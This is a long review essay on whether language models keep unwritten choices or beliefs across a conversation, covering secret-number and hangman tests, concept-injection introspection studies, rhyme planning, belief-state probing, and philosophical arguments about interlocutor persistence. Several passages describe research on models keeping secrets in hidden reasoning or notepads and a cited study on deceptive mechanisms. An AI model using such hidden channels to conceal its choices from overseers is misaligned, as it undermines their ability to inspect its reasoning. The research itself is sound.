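Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. They then wrote the model's reply themselves, saying that it had thought of a number, and asked whether it was 1, or 2, and so on, with one question per conversation. They tested 17 models and asked about each number 200 times, for a total of 2,000 conversations per model.

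Suppose the model holds a number *x*, which it chose before the question and independently of it, and suppose it answers honestly. It then says yes to the number *i* exactly when *x* = *i*, so

$$P(\text{yes to } i)=P(x=i),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{yes to } i)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(x=i)=1$$

The probabilities of a yes to each number add up to 1 because the model holds exactly one of the ten numbers. This is true even if it picks some numbers more often than others. For example, a player who thinks of 7 in 60% of games and of 3 in the rest will say yes to 7 in 60% of games, yes to 3 in 40%, and no to every other number.

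Only three of the 17 models had sums close to 1: Llama 3.1 8B with 0.980, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 1.085, and Llama 3.1 405B with 1.195. Eleven had sums below 0.05, and seven of those always answered no to every number. The May and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o both scored 0. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models hold no number and instead estimate whether a guess is likely to be right. A random guess is right one time in ten, so "no" is usually correct.

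A sum of 0 shows that a model isn't honestly reporting a number it holds. It could still hold one and fail to report it, since the calculation assumes honesty. If a model holds no number but is only allowed to answer yes or no, "no" is arguably the truthful answer to all ten questions.

A sum near 1 doesn't prove that a model holds a number either. When Huang and colleagues changed the range to 1 to 3, GPT-4o's sum rose to 2.18, so on average it answered yes to more than two of the three numbers. The sum was 2.025 for 1 to 9 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. If the model held a number, the sum would be 1 for every range, so the result of 1.085 looks like a coincidence.

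The experiment also allows a much stricter test than the sum. The researchers wrote the model's reply themselves, so the software drew no token at random before the question. Since the network computes its state from the text and the fixed weights, all 200 conversations should reach the question in the same state. If that state contained a number, it would be the same number every time, and the model would always answer yes to that number and no to any other. GPT-4o answered yes to 7 in 60.5% of conversations, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. That spread must come mainly from the random draw of "yes" or "no".

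Commercial servers complicate this a little. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the odds of each answer to the tenth power, so 1-to-4 odds of a "yes" to 6 should shrink to about one in a million. GPT-4o still said yes to 6 in 8.5% of conversations, so its state, or the odds computed from it, must have varied between conversations, perhaps through the rounding differences that Thinking Machines Lab traced to batching. If such differences had picked a number for the model, as a coin toss might, the sum would have been 1 for the shorter ranges as well, and it was not.

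Huang and colleagues also played a version of twenty questions with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. The model had to think of an object and then answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. After each answer, a program checked whether anything on a fixed list of objects still fitted all the answers. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average, and GPT-4o did so in 173, after an average of 75.

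A player will eventually contradict itself if it has no object in mind, but also if it is bad at judging weights. To separate these causes, Huang and colleagues repeated the game and named the object for GPT-4o at every step. It still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 games. When they also gave it the correct order of all the objects by weight, size and so on, it failed in 145. Most of the failures remained even though the model no longer had to keep an object in mind, which counts against the researchers' view that the improvement confirms this is the main difficulty. Small errors add up over 250 questions. If each question carried a 0.6% risk of a contradiction, only about 22% of games would finish without one, close to the 21% that GPT-4o completed when the researchers named the object.

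Their third test is based on a magic trick. The model has to think of four numbers, write the list out twice in its head, and follow instructions for moving and removing numbers, one of which sets a number aside. If it makes no mistakes, the last number left matches the one set aside. Most models that answered directly succeeded in under 6% of 150 attempts, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, in 26%. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, succeeded in all 150. But the researchers had again written all the earlier replies, so DeepSeek-R1 could only have chosen its four numbers after the last instruction, not remembered them from earlier in the conversation.

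### Hangman and hidden notes

The models in those tests date from 2024 and early 2025. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested newer ones and also offered a proof that a model restricted to the visible conversation cannot play the host in hangman. The host chooses a secret word and shows the player where each guessed letter occurs in it. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e" and the player guesses G. A host who chose "game" has to reveal a G, while a host who chose "lake" has to say there is none. Write *H* for the conversation so far, *g* for the guess, and *R* for the reply that the rules require. Then

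$$R(\text{game},H,g)\neq R(\text{lake},H,g),\qquad \text{but the model draws its reply from } \pi(\,\cdot\mid H,g)$$

The probabilities *π* depend only on the conversation and the guess, which are the same in both cases, so the model can't give the right reply in both.

The proof assumes that the secret could have been different while the conversation stayed the same. It therefore doesn't apply to a model that uses the word "game" every time it plays hangman. That model's replies depend only on the text and its weights, and they are always consistent, but the player still can't tell whether the word is "game" or "lake". A less predictable model could derive the word from the exact wording of the player's first message. So the proof rules out a secret that the model picks by chance and leaves unwritten, but not one that it computes from the text in the same way each time. Recomputation would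 reproduce the second kind of secret even if the cache were lost.

To test whether models keep secrets in this way, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word, using the revealed word and four others that also fitted the board. The model passed if it answered yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. Four open-weight models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families passed in only 2% to 12% of games. The smallest model often answered no to every word, and a larger one tended to answer yes to several.

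In those games the researchers deleted the models' reasoning after each turn. When they kept it, the same four models passed in 82% to 98% of games. They also gave the models a private notepad, which the software updated each turn and returned to the model with the next message. The best version passed in 76% to 100% of games with notes that typically stayed under 100 tokens. The software hides both the reasoning and the notes from the player, but they are text in the token record, so recomputation restores them.

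Baldelli and colleagues found the same failure in the chat products that ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A service that keeps the reasoning from earlier turns should do better, because the secret word would still be in the record. Similarly, if the model wrote "Tuesday" for the surprise lunch in its hidden reasoning at turn 2 and the application kept it, the model can read that choice at turn 40. Otherwise, the model will most likely pick a day at the moment the user asks for it.

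Keeping the earlier reasoning helped little in a second game, in which the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness. Qwen3 32B passed in 12% of games without the reasoning and in 16% with it. Without the reasoning, it often named the illness. A model can therefore score low in these games because it reveals its secret, as well as because it has none.

A game described in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) could show more precisely when a model settles on an answer. The model receives ten numbered options, and a program writes the model's replies to five questions. The replies to two of the questions narrow the options to number 8, and the other three exclude nothing. Researchers can stop the game at any of six points and examine the model. In some versions, the opening instructions state that the model's secret choice is number 8. A model told this should favour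 number 8 from the start, whereas a model that works out its answer from earlier replies should favour it only once those replies have ruled out the other options.

### Concepts inserted into earlier activations

The guessing games show that models rarely make a secret choice and stick to it, but unwritten information in a model's state could still affect what it does later. Researchers can test this by adding information to the state without changing the text. Lindsey (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Adding this vector to the residual stream inserts the concept into the model's processing.

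In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations at positions before the replaced word, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for saying it. Adding the vector later, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect.

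The visible text was the same whether or not Lindsey added the vector, so the difference in the answers came from the state at the earlier positions. Lindsey had considered that a model could answer such a question either by working out again from the text what it would have said or by consulting what it had computed at the time. The result suggests that Claude at least partly consults what it computed earlier. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other models. Lindsey used only one or a few wordings for each experiment and warns that inserted vectors do not occur in training.

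In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran a related test that separates the insertion from the question more cleanly. They used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and added a concept vector only while it built the KV cache for the first turn, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then removed the vector, asked in a second turn whether someone had inserted a concept, and measured the probability of "yes". Anything the model detected had to come from the first turn's stored keys and values.

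With a plain question, the insertion raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the researchers first gave the model a document explaining how the cache passes information forward, the probability was 0.8% without an insertion and 39.9% with one. The model could also sometimes identify the concept from a list of nine. It was right in 99.9% of trials for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". The researchers read these choices from a layer near the end of the network, because the signal weakened before it reached the output.

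An inserted vector might simply make the model more likely to say yes. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested this with questions unrelated to insertions. Answers to simple factual questions hardly moved, and random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. But "yes" became up to 25.8 percentage points more likely on misleading questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, and under some prompts these answers shifted more than answers to the question about insertions. This makes it doubtful that the model recognises an insertion as an insertion. Success in naming concepts is better evidence that specific information survived in the cache, although results varied between models. The explanatory document that helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

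Both studies mainly compared runs with and without an insertion. Testing persistence would also involve discarding the cache after the insertion, rebuilding it from the text, and then questioning the model. As with the altered value vector in the intervention test, the change should disappear, because the text contains no trace of it. Qwen's probability of "yes" should drop from 39.9% back to 0.8%, and Claude should go back to calling "bread" an accident.

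In an online summary of the Qwen study, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues (vgel is Pearson-Vogel's username) describe the KV cache as a persistent hidden state within a conversation. They add that providers may recompute the cache instead of keeping it, but that this is "identical from the model's POV". Both claims are reasonable, but they apply to different cases. Recomputation makes no difference to a state that came from the text, but the experiment works only because the inserted state did not come from the text. The experiment proves that later processing reads the stored state and can detect a change to it. In normal use nobody alters the state, so later processing could read a rebuilt cache just as well.

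### Words planned ahead

Models also form unwritten content without anyone inserting it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" and another possible rhyme, "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that position, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

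This is good evidence that content can shape a whole line before appearing in it. It counts against Huang and colleagues' conclusion that models never plan and only react to the text after the fact. A planned rhyme is quite different from a secret number, though, because the poem's first line strongly limits what the rhyme can be and leads the network to the same candidates every time. If a server lost the cache halfway through the second line, recomputation would produce "rabbit" and "habit" again at the line break.

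Some tests for unwritten commitments rely on recomputation. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a preliminary test of whether Qwen3-8B settles on an answer before writing it. To get the activations at six points in a reply, the researchers ran the finished text through the network again instead of recording the activations as the model wrote. The method is sound only if the recomputed state contains whatever commitment the original state contained.

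A model can therefore be expected to keep an unwritten plan between uses if the text determines the plan. But it cannot silently make a choice that the text leaves open, as a person does when secretly picking a number. Apart from rounding errors, chance enters only when the software samples a token, and every sampled token goes into the record. Those tokens could in principle determine an unwritten choice, so that a model that had written "Done" would later pick Tuesday, and one that had written "Done!" would pick Friday. The low scores at hangman suggest that models seldom choose this way.

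### Storing a fact and retrieving it later

The date of the meeting is an easier case, since the user stated it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct carries a stated fact from the point where it reads it to the point where it needs it. They used very short stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains. It answered 95.7% of such questions correctly, and the researchers studied those cases. The stories test how the model tracks characters' beliefs, but it could carry any fact the same way.

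Prakash and colleagues found that the network labels the people, containers and drinks by order of appearance, so Bob is the first person, the bottle the first container, and beer the first drink. At the word "coffee", the residual stream holds the label for the second drink together with the labels for Carla and the cup, which act as an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the network builds the same address at the end of the text. Attention matches the two addresses and retrieves the label for the second drink. The network then uses that label in a similar step to find the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these steps a lookback.

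To test this account, they ran the network on a second version of the story with its two sentences in the opposite order. They then copied the residual vectors at the drinks from the second run into the first. If those vectors contained addresses and labels, the model should now answer the question about Carla with the wrong drink. It answered "beer", most reliably when they copied the vectors in layers 33 to 38 of the network's 80. Copying vectors that held only the drinks' names would not have had this effect.

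The network thus does part of the work when it reads the story and the rest when the question arrives. Because the question comes after the story, the network stores information in a form that could help answer many questions. If it treats the meeting in the same way, the keys at "Thursday" would mark the word as the meeting's new date, and a query at turn 40 would use that mark to retrieve it. Until then, the stored numbers don't change, and the network doesn't need to compute anything about the date. A conversation of forty turns is much longer than these stories, so the network may handle it differently.

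The experiment on forced words fits the same pattern. In Lindsey's account, when someone asks the model about an earlier answer, the model compares that answer with what it had computed just before the answer appeared. It doesn't need to keep its intention active in the meantime.

### Contents that stay active from token to token

In other experiments, content stayed active while the model wrote about something else. Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The activations at the words of the sentence moved towards the vector for "aquariums", and more strongly than when the models were told not to think about it. In Claude Opus 4.1 this signal was gone by the last layer, so it had no effect on the copied sentence.

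*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports similar cases in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues developed a method to find the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across many texts. When the model counted to five after an instruction to introspect deeply, words such as "thoughts", "halfway" and "done" appeared in its activations but not in its output. They compare these contents to a global workspace, which in one theory of the brain is a shared store that makes selected information available to many processes at once.

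According to that theory, the brain maintains such information by circulating activity between regions. Gurnee and colleagues note that the sharing they found happens within one forward pass, without such loops. The word "aquariums" can still be present at every position of the copied sentence, because attention can retrieve it from the instruction at each new token. Lindsey also suggests this explanation. The model may therefore be retrieving the same thought a dozen times rather than holding it throughout the sentence.

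In their part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, write that transformers largely lack self-sustaining activity and only respond to input. This is one of their main reservations, though they accept two partial substitutes: the layers carry out steps in order, and each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass.

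They also proposed a test of whether the workspace bridges gaps in time. It uses sequences in which the first word determines the last, so one that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", and the number of words between them varies. In preliminary results from Anthropic, removing the workspace contents made the model worse at completing the longer sequences but not those in which the two words were adjacent. The workspace may hold "violin" across the gap. But the keys and values at "violin" remain available throughout, so the model could also need the workspace to store the word in a usable form or to look it up at the end.

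### An estimate that changes with every token

The strongest case for a state that the model updates comes from a more mathematical experiment. Suppose a machine has two hidden settings, A and B, and prints one letter at a time, either F or Q. It prints F 80% of the time in setting A and 30% of the time in setting B, and after each letter it has a 10% chance of switching settings. Someone who sees only the letters can still estimate the setting. If A and B start out equally likely, the chance that the machine is in A rises to 68% after one F and 78% after a second. A Q then brings it back to 50%.

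Mathematicians call such a machine a hidden Markov model, and the observer's current probabilities the belief state. Writing *η* for those probabilities and *T*<sup>(x)</sup> for the table of chances that the machine prints the letter *x* and moves from one setting to another, each new letter updates the belief state by

$$\eta_t=\frac{\eta_{t-1}\,T^{(x_t)}}{\eta_{t-1}\,T^{(x_t)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The belief state never appears in the text, and it changes with every letter.

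Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, fed sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such machines to six open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, without telling them how the machines worked. The models' predictions of the next letter improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off. The researchers then estimated the belief state from the residual stream with a linear formula, fitted on 1,000 positions and tested on 4,000 others. The fit, measured by R², peaked between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The fit almost disappeared when they shuffled the belief states or replaced them with random ones.

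They also changed the part of the residual stream that carried the estimate. Setting it to an unrelated value made the model's predictions much worse, while setting it to the matching value left them about as good as before. The model therefore uses the estimate, and it has one at every letter without being asked for it. This is closer to a maintained belief than anything in the stories about Bob and Carla, but it is a belief only in the technical sense of a set of probabilities. The researchers had also selected machines whose output the models could predict well.

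The formula computes each estimate from the previous one, but the network doesn't have to. It could compute the estimate at each position from the letters themselves, using the keys and values of earlier positions, and the linear readings would look the same. Researchers could use the intervention test to distinguish the two methods, by changing the estimate at one letter and checking whether the estimates at the following letters change too.

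The model also doesn't need to look far back to make these estimates. For the four machines that Balcells and colleagues examine most closely, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as an ideal observer who remembers only the last 4 to 11 letters, though its activations contained somewhat more information than its predictions used. Still, most of the evidence for a continuously updated state comes from text where letters more than a dozen back hardly matter, whereas the date of the meeting has to remain available for 38 turns.

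## The argument that there are only momentary reconstructions

Experiments can show that a model's later processing uses what its earlier processing stored. They can't show that anyone held a belief in the meantime. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that no one did. His paper *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) says that chatbot users experience a "persisting interlocutor illusion". They feel that one assistant or companion is present throughout a conversation, although no such being exists. The argument has four premises:

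1. Each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, and copies of the model in different data centres may handle different steps.
2. Only the written transcript carries over from one step to the next.
3. Each copy could rebuild beliefs and desires that suit the transcript, but the model's activations at one step leave those at the next largely undetermined, so the mental states would probably differ a good deal.
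4. Every reasonable theory of personal identity requires more psychological continuity than this.

Birch concludes that no interlocutor persists through the conversation. He imagines a chat in which a data centre in Vancouver handles one step, one in Virginia the next and one in Texas the one after. An interlocutor that persisted throughout would have to jump between data centres and be at the right one before each prompt arrived.

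Birch compares this to seeing a doctor in Britain. When he was growing up, patients saw the same general practitioner every time. Now they see a different one at each visit, and the notes are the only continuity. If a doctor offered to write very detailed transcripts so that the next doctor would count as the same person, no patient would accept that, and Birch thinks a chatbot's transcript fails in the same way.

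In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, the philosophers Keeling and Street (2026) interpret Birch as allowing that a single forward pass could have momentary mental states. On this view, the model may believe at turn 40 that the meeting is on Thursday, but nothing has held that belief continuously since turn 2.

### From the interlocutor to a single belief

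Birch's conclusion is about a whole interlocutor, but it seems easy to extend to a single belief. A belief needs a believer, so if nobody lasts from turn 2 to turn 40, nobody believes throughout those turns that the meeting is on Thursday. In the example of the doctors, the first writes down that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and the second reads the note and comes to believe it. The practice has kept the information, but each doctor has had a separate belief.

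But many theories explain the persistence of a person partly by the persistence of beliefs. In Derek Parfit's version, as Keeling and Street describe it, psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of psychological connections, which are direct causal links such as a memory of an experience, a lasting belief or an intention that someone later carries out. On this account, we have to know which beliefs last before we can say whether a person does, so Birch can't use the absence of a lasting person to prove that no belief lasts.

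Parfit's theory also sets a threshold, counting someone as strongly connected from one day to the next if at least half as many direct connections hold as in a normal life. A system could therefore keep a few beliefs while falling far short of being a lasting person. A person can also lose a belief and continue to exist, as when someone forgets an appointment.

Keeling and Street distinguish two readings of Birch's argument. On the weaker one, continuity fails only when different copies of a model, or different routes through one model, handle the conversation. On the stronger one, it fails between any two forward passes, even on the same machine. They prefer the weaker reading because Birch emphasises distant data centres so heavily. But Birch also says that activations underdetermine one another within a single stretch of text, which fits the stronger reading better. On the stronger reading,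 the belief about Thursday would fail before the model had finished writing "Noted", while on the weaker reading it could last from turn 2 to turn 40 on a quiet server and fail on a busy one.

### Data centres and experts

Birch supports the first premise by misleadingly describing mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large systems, as many separately trained networks with a mechanism that sends each user's query to the most relevant one. Beckmann and Butlin explain that such a model replaces the perceptron layer in each block with several alternative networks, the experts, and a router selects among them for each token. All tokens share the attention layers, and every expert reads from and adds to the same residual stream. Developers normally train the experts together as parts of one network. The single word "Thursday" may pass through dozens of experts across the model's blocks,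 and its keys and values are available to later tokens whichever experts those tokens use.

The experts that process one token must be close together, because chatbots write much faster than they could if each token had to travel between distant data centres. Light in an optical fibre takes about 19 milliseconds to cover the roughly 3,800 km between Vancouver and Virginia. If a model with 80 blocks had to send a vector to an expert that far away and back in every block, the trips would take about three seconds per token, and a 200-token reply would take ten minutes.

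Birch's claim is easier to defend if he means that whole copies of a model run in many places and that successive messages can go to different copies. Beckmann and Butlin accept this and mention a similar example from the philosopher David Chalmers, with steps in New York, Texas and California. It is less clear how often this happens. Birch says that in most cases no single local copy handles the whole conversation, but a provider saves money by sending the next message to the machine that already has the cache.

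The first premise doesn't require different machines in different places. Even if one machine in Virginia handled all forty turns, each forward pass would end before the next began, and the machine would be working on other people's conversations at the same time. Birch could say that no piece of hardware belongs to this conversation in the way that a brain belongs to a person. That is true, but many things last without hardware of their own. A bank account, for example, stays the same account when different computers process the deposits. Persistence depends on how one stage of the conversation leads to the next, which the other premises address.

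### What crosses the gap

The second premise is true of some conversations and false of others. If the user replies within a few minutes and the message reaches the same machine, the keys and values at "Thursday" are usually still in the cache, so they persist until the next turn along with the text. Birch's argument requires servers to erase the cache after each reply, but the large providers typically keep it for at least a few minutes. With an ordinary cache lifetime, only the text remains after a two-hour break.

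Birch could answer that an idle cache is just a second record, written in numbers instead of words, and that nobody is thinking while it sits in a server's memory. This is a reasonable view of the time between messages, but the same reasoning would make a sleeping person's memory traces mere records, so it can't show by itself that a belief has lapsed.

Beckmann and Butlin object to the second premise on different grounds. They argue that the links from each position to earlier ones, which they call "attention streams", carry far richer connections than a transcript could preserve. They count 64,000 streams for Llama 3 70B in a text of about 100 tokens. The same calculation gives about 5.1 million for the conversation about the meeting, which has 8,000 tokens at turn 40. Only 640 of those (8 heads × 80 layers) lead back to any one position, such as the word "Thursday".

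They also argue that the streams carry states resembling beliefs and intentions. When the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball remains available over many tokens, they say, the model sustains something like a belief. The planned rhyme "rabbit" resembles an intention because it forms before the line is written, guides the writing of the line and brings about the word it represents. They call such links "quasi-psychological" connections, which Birch's account leaves out.

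The text and the weights determine everything in the streams, apart from rounding, so the streams contain no further information, and it is unclear in what sense they could be "richer".

The cached state can still be richer than the text in other ways. A sudoku puzzle determines its solution, but a person who has the solved grid doesn't need to work it out. The cached state is like the solved grid, since the network has already worked out that "Thursday" is the meeting's new date and doesn't have to do it again. The streams also let earlier processing affect later processing by many separate routes.

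Both advantages disappear when the server discards the cache. Beckmann and Butlin offer two readings of this case. On the first, each server has its own virtual instance, which begins by reconstructing its predecessor's history. On the second, there is a single virtual instance whose states the servers rebuild from time to time. They find the second plausible because the weights stay the same and the rebuilt cache is extremely similar to the old one. They describe the continuity as "interrupted but not broken", since the earlier states produced the transcript from which the network reliably reconstructs the later ones.

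This works for the model's own replies but not for the date, because the user wrote the sentence about Thursday and the model answered only "Noted". So once the cache is gone, Birch can keep his second premise for this belief. Beckmann and Butlin's best remaining point is that the network rebuilds the state faithfully, which counts against Birch's third premise.

Their account has another odd consequence, which they accept. If mental states consist in internal representations, any mental states the original computation had will occur again during the rebuild. People don't relearn the week's appointments when they wake up, but after lunch the network would learn the date a second time, along with everything else in 39 turns of conversation, and would process much of it in parallel.

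Cheng (2026), in *Persona Without Substrate*, criticises a different part of Beckmann and Butlin's paper, where they use "persona vectors" to identify minds. These are directions in the residual stream that correspond to character traits, such as a tendency to flatter. Researchers can find or produce them by prompting a model, by training it further or by adding a vector while it runs. Cheng tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, and found that the directions from prompts did not align with the changes from training. Cheng concludes that a direction may carry different content depending on how researchers obtained it.

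A rebuilt cache avoids this problem, because the network produces both states by reading the same text with the same weights. The criticism matters more for experiments on inserted concepts, because a "bread" vector that a researcher adds may not carry the same content as the representation a model forms when it reads about bread.

### Whether random sampling breaks continuity

Birch's third premise is that the activations at one step "greatly" underdetermine those at the next. During a reply, this is because each token is drawn at random. In a footnote, Birch allows for an exception at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token and the state at one step does determine the next. It would be strange if an interlocutor existed at temperature 0 and vanished at 0.1, so whether one exists probably doesn't depend on determinism.

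The draw also leaves less open than "greatly" suggests. Write *C*ₙ for the keys and values up to token *n*, and *s*ₙ₊₁ for the next token. With the weights fixed,

$$C_{n+1}=g_W(C_n,\,s_{n+1})$$

where *g* is the computation that adds one position to the cache. Given the earlier state, all that is missing is one token. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so it takes at most 17 bits to specify which one the software drew. The network then adds about 2.6 million bits of keys and values for that token.

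Chance affects human decisions too. Someone who can't choose between two restaurants and tosses a coin doesn't become a different person when it lands heads. The person had already narrowed the options to those two, and a language model's probabilities limit the random draw in a similar way.

Birch could reply that small differences add up. A 200-token reply involves 200 draws, and an early one could turn a plan for the week into a question about the budget. The user's next message is even less predictable from the model's state. This is true, but it is also true of people. Nobody can tell from a woman's brain at noon what a colleague will say to her at two, and she may be thinking about something different by then, but her belief about the date of a meeting can still last all afternoon. To show a lack of continuity, Birch would have to show that new events replace the earlier states rather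 than merely add to them.

Sampling cannot directly change the keys and values at the word "Thursday", because every token the model draws comes after that word and causal masking keeps later tokens from affecting earlier positions. Sampling could still interfere with the belief indirectly. If the software drew "Wednesday" in a summary at turn 20, later processing might pick up the mistake. The model would then have conflicting information about the date, as a person might after misreading a note.

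### A second doctor exactly like the first

Keeling and Street think the doctor analogy fails because two doctors differ in ways that two running copies of a model do not. They say that if the second doctor were a functional duplicate of the first, with identical memories and dispositions, she would presumably be psychologically continuous with the first. The analogy is also weak because a doctor's notes leave out most of what happened in the room, while the token record of a text conversation can contain everything the model received.

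Birch makes the good reply that duplicates can exist side by side. A server could send the same transcript to two copies of the model at the same moment. If one planned a rehearsal for Wednesday and the other asked what time the meeting started, both would be equally good duplicates of whatever had been answering before, but they couldn't both be the one interlocutor. Similarity also isn't enough under Keeling and Street's own definition, on which continuity consists in causal relations between earlier and later mental states. Two copies of a model are alike because they have the same weights and read the same text, and neither needs to have received anything from the other.

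A closer comparison would be a single doctor whose memory of each appointment vanishes as the patient leaves. Before the next visit, she reads a word-for-word transcript that restores her earlier state. Most people would say the patient has one doctor, because the doctor's character, training and general knowledge last throughout. It is much less clear that she believed the patient was allergic to penicillin between visits, when she couldn't have answered a question about it. So the doctor can persist even if this belief does not, a possibility that Birch's version with two doctors hides.

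The weights are the obvious candidate for a language model's counterpart to the lasting doctor, because they contain the general knowledge and dispositions that every copy shares. Beckmann and Butlin report Chalmers's objection that a model in this sense is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. A set of weights is also used in a vast number of conversations at once, most of which have nothing to do with this meeting.

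Keeling and Street concede that exact duplication won't cover every case, since a service may send simple questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. They suggest that sufficiently similar models might be enough, but they accept that continuity would then be an illusion in many conversations and real in many others. They also concede too much by granting Birch's claim that different routes through a mixture-of-experts model would break continuity. The router chooses experts using each token's vector, so the route changes from token to token in any reply. When the network reprocesses the same text with the same weights, nearly every token should go to the same experts as before.

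### Threads that pass between models

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that users talk to virtual entities bound to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to hardware. The software engineer Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition of a thread as a series of instances, each of which succeeds the one before. One instance succeeds another if it receives the other's conversational history, including the latest input and output, as its context. Chalmers describes succession as roughly a memory relation, and sympathises with psychological accounts of identity.

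On this view, moving the conversation from Vancouver to Virginia changes nothing important. If the servers in Virginia receive the history, the thread continues, even if no one kept the cache. The same interlocutor reads about Thursday at turn 2 and plans the rehearsal at turn 40.

Birch can reply that his doctors form a thread too. Each receives the last one's complete notes, but they still aren't one person. Passing on a history is not enough to make them one unless receiving it counts as remembering. Chalmers could point out that the instances of one model are far more similar than two doctors are, but his definition doesn't require similarity, because it lets a thread run from one model to another.

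Beckmann and Butlin reject threads for this reason. They imagine that the model writing the rhyme about the rabbit is switched off after "His hunger" and another model takes over. The new model receives those two words but none of the keys and values the first model computed, so it builds its own from the text and might finish the line as "grew into a lifelong habit". They argue that such a switch replaces all the belief-like and intention-like states at once, for no rational reason, and that the conversation then contains two minds in succession. They grant that brain surgery might do something similar to a person, so whether the individual survives is debatable.

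A plainly stated date is more likely to survive the switch than an unwritten rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin expect the new model to recreate some states with similar content, such as the topic of the conversation, and it would surely also read the date as "Thursday". Chalmers could say that one interlocutor has kept its belief, while Beckmann and Butlin would say that a second mind has formed the same belief.

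Congdon takes the objection further. He imagines two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, taking turns to write single tokens of one reply. He hasn't tried it, but he expects the result to be coherent. He asks where the thread would be, and concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist token by token, each the product of the preceding text and the weights that produced it. This is close to the stronger reading of Birch. However, each model would have to process the other's tokens too, so each could build a complete set of keys and values for the conversation, including the word "Thursday". The example shows that one coherent reply can come from two sets of states, but not that either set lasts only for a token.

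Chalmers also avoids claiming that these entities have real beliefs. He says a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. By this standard, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Chalmers says such states are easy to have. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI consciousness, notes that this leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are genuine. A thread can keep a quasi-belief about Thursday because the model would give the right date whenever someone asked. Birch could accept all of this and still deny that any real belief lasts.

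### Characters as patterns in the conversation

Keeling and Street locate the interlocutor in the conversation itself, where the user and the model each try to predict the other and make themselves predictable. They think Birch is wrong to assume that the interlocutor's mind, if it has one, must be inside the model that produces the text. If the interlocutor is in the conversation, it doesn't matter how many models or machines help to sustain it.

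Those who think the belief persists rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of something than listing every detail. Their example is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. A glider consists of five live cells, and every four steps the same shape reappears one square further along the diagonal. No cell moves, but anyone who spots the glider can predict where it will be without computing the whole grid. Similarly, a full description of the model's state at turn 40 would take gigabytes, while "it believes the meeting is on Thursday" takes one line and lets us predict that the model will suggest rehearsing on Wednesday.

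Keeling and Street use a game of Dungeons and Dragons to show that something can lack a mind even if ascribing beliefs and desires to it helps with prediction. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Ascribing beliefs and desires to the characters makes the game easier to predict. But a simpler explanation, with only Roberta's and Callum's minds in it, predicts the game more reliably, so the characters have no minds of their own. Keeling and Street deny that this reasoning applies to chatbots. They reject both the idea that the user is playing alone, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* does with a volleyball named Wilson, and the idea that the model has a mind and plays a character without one.

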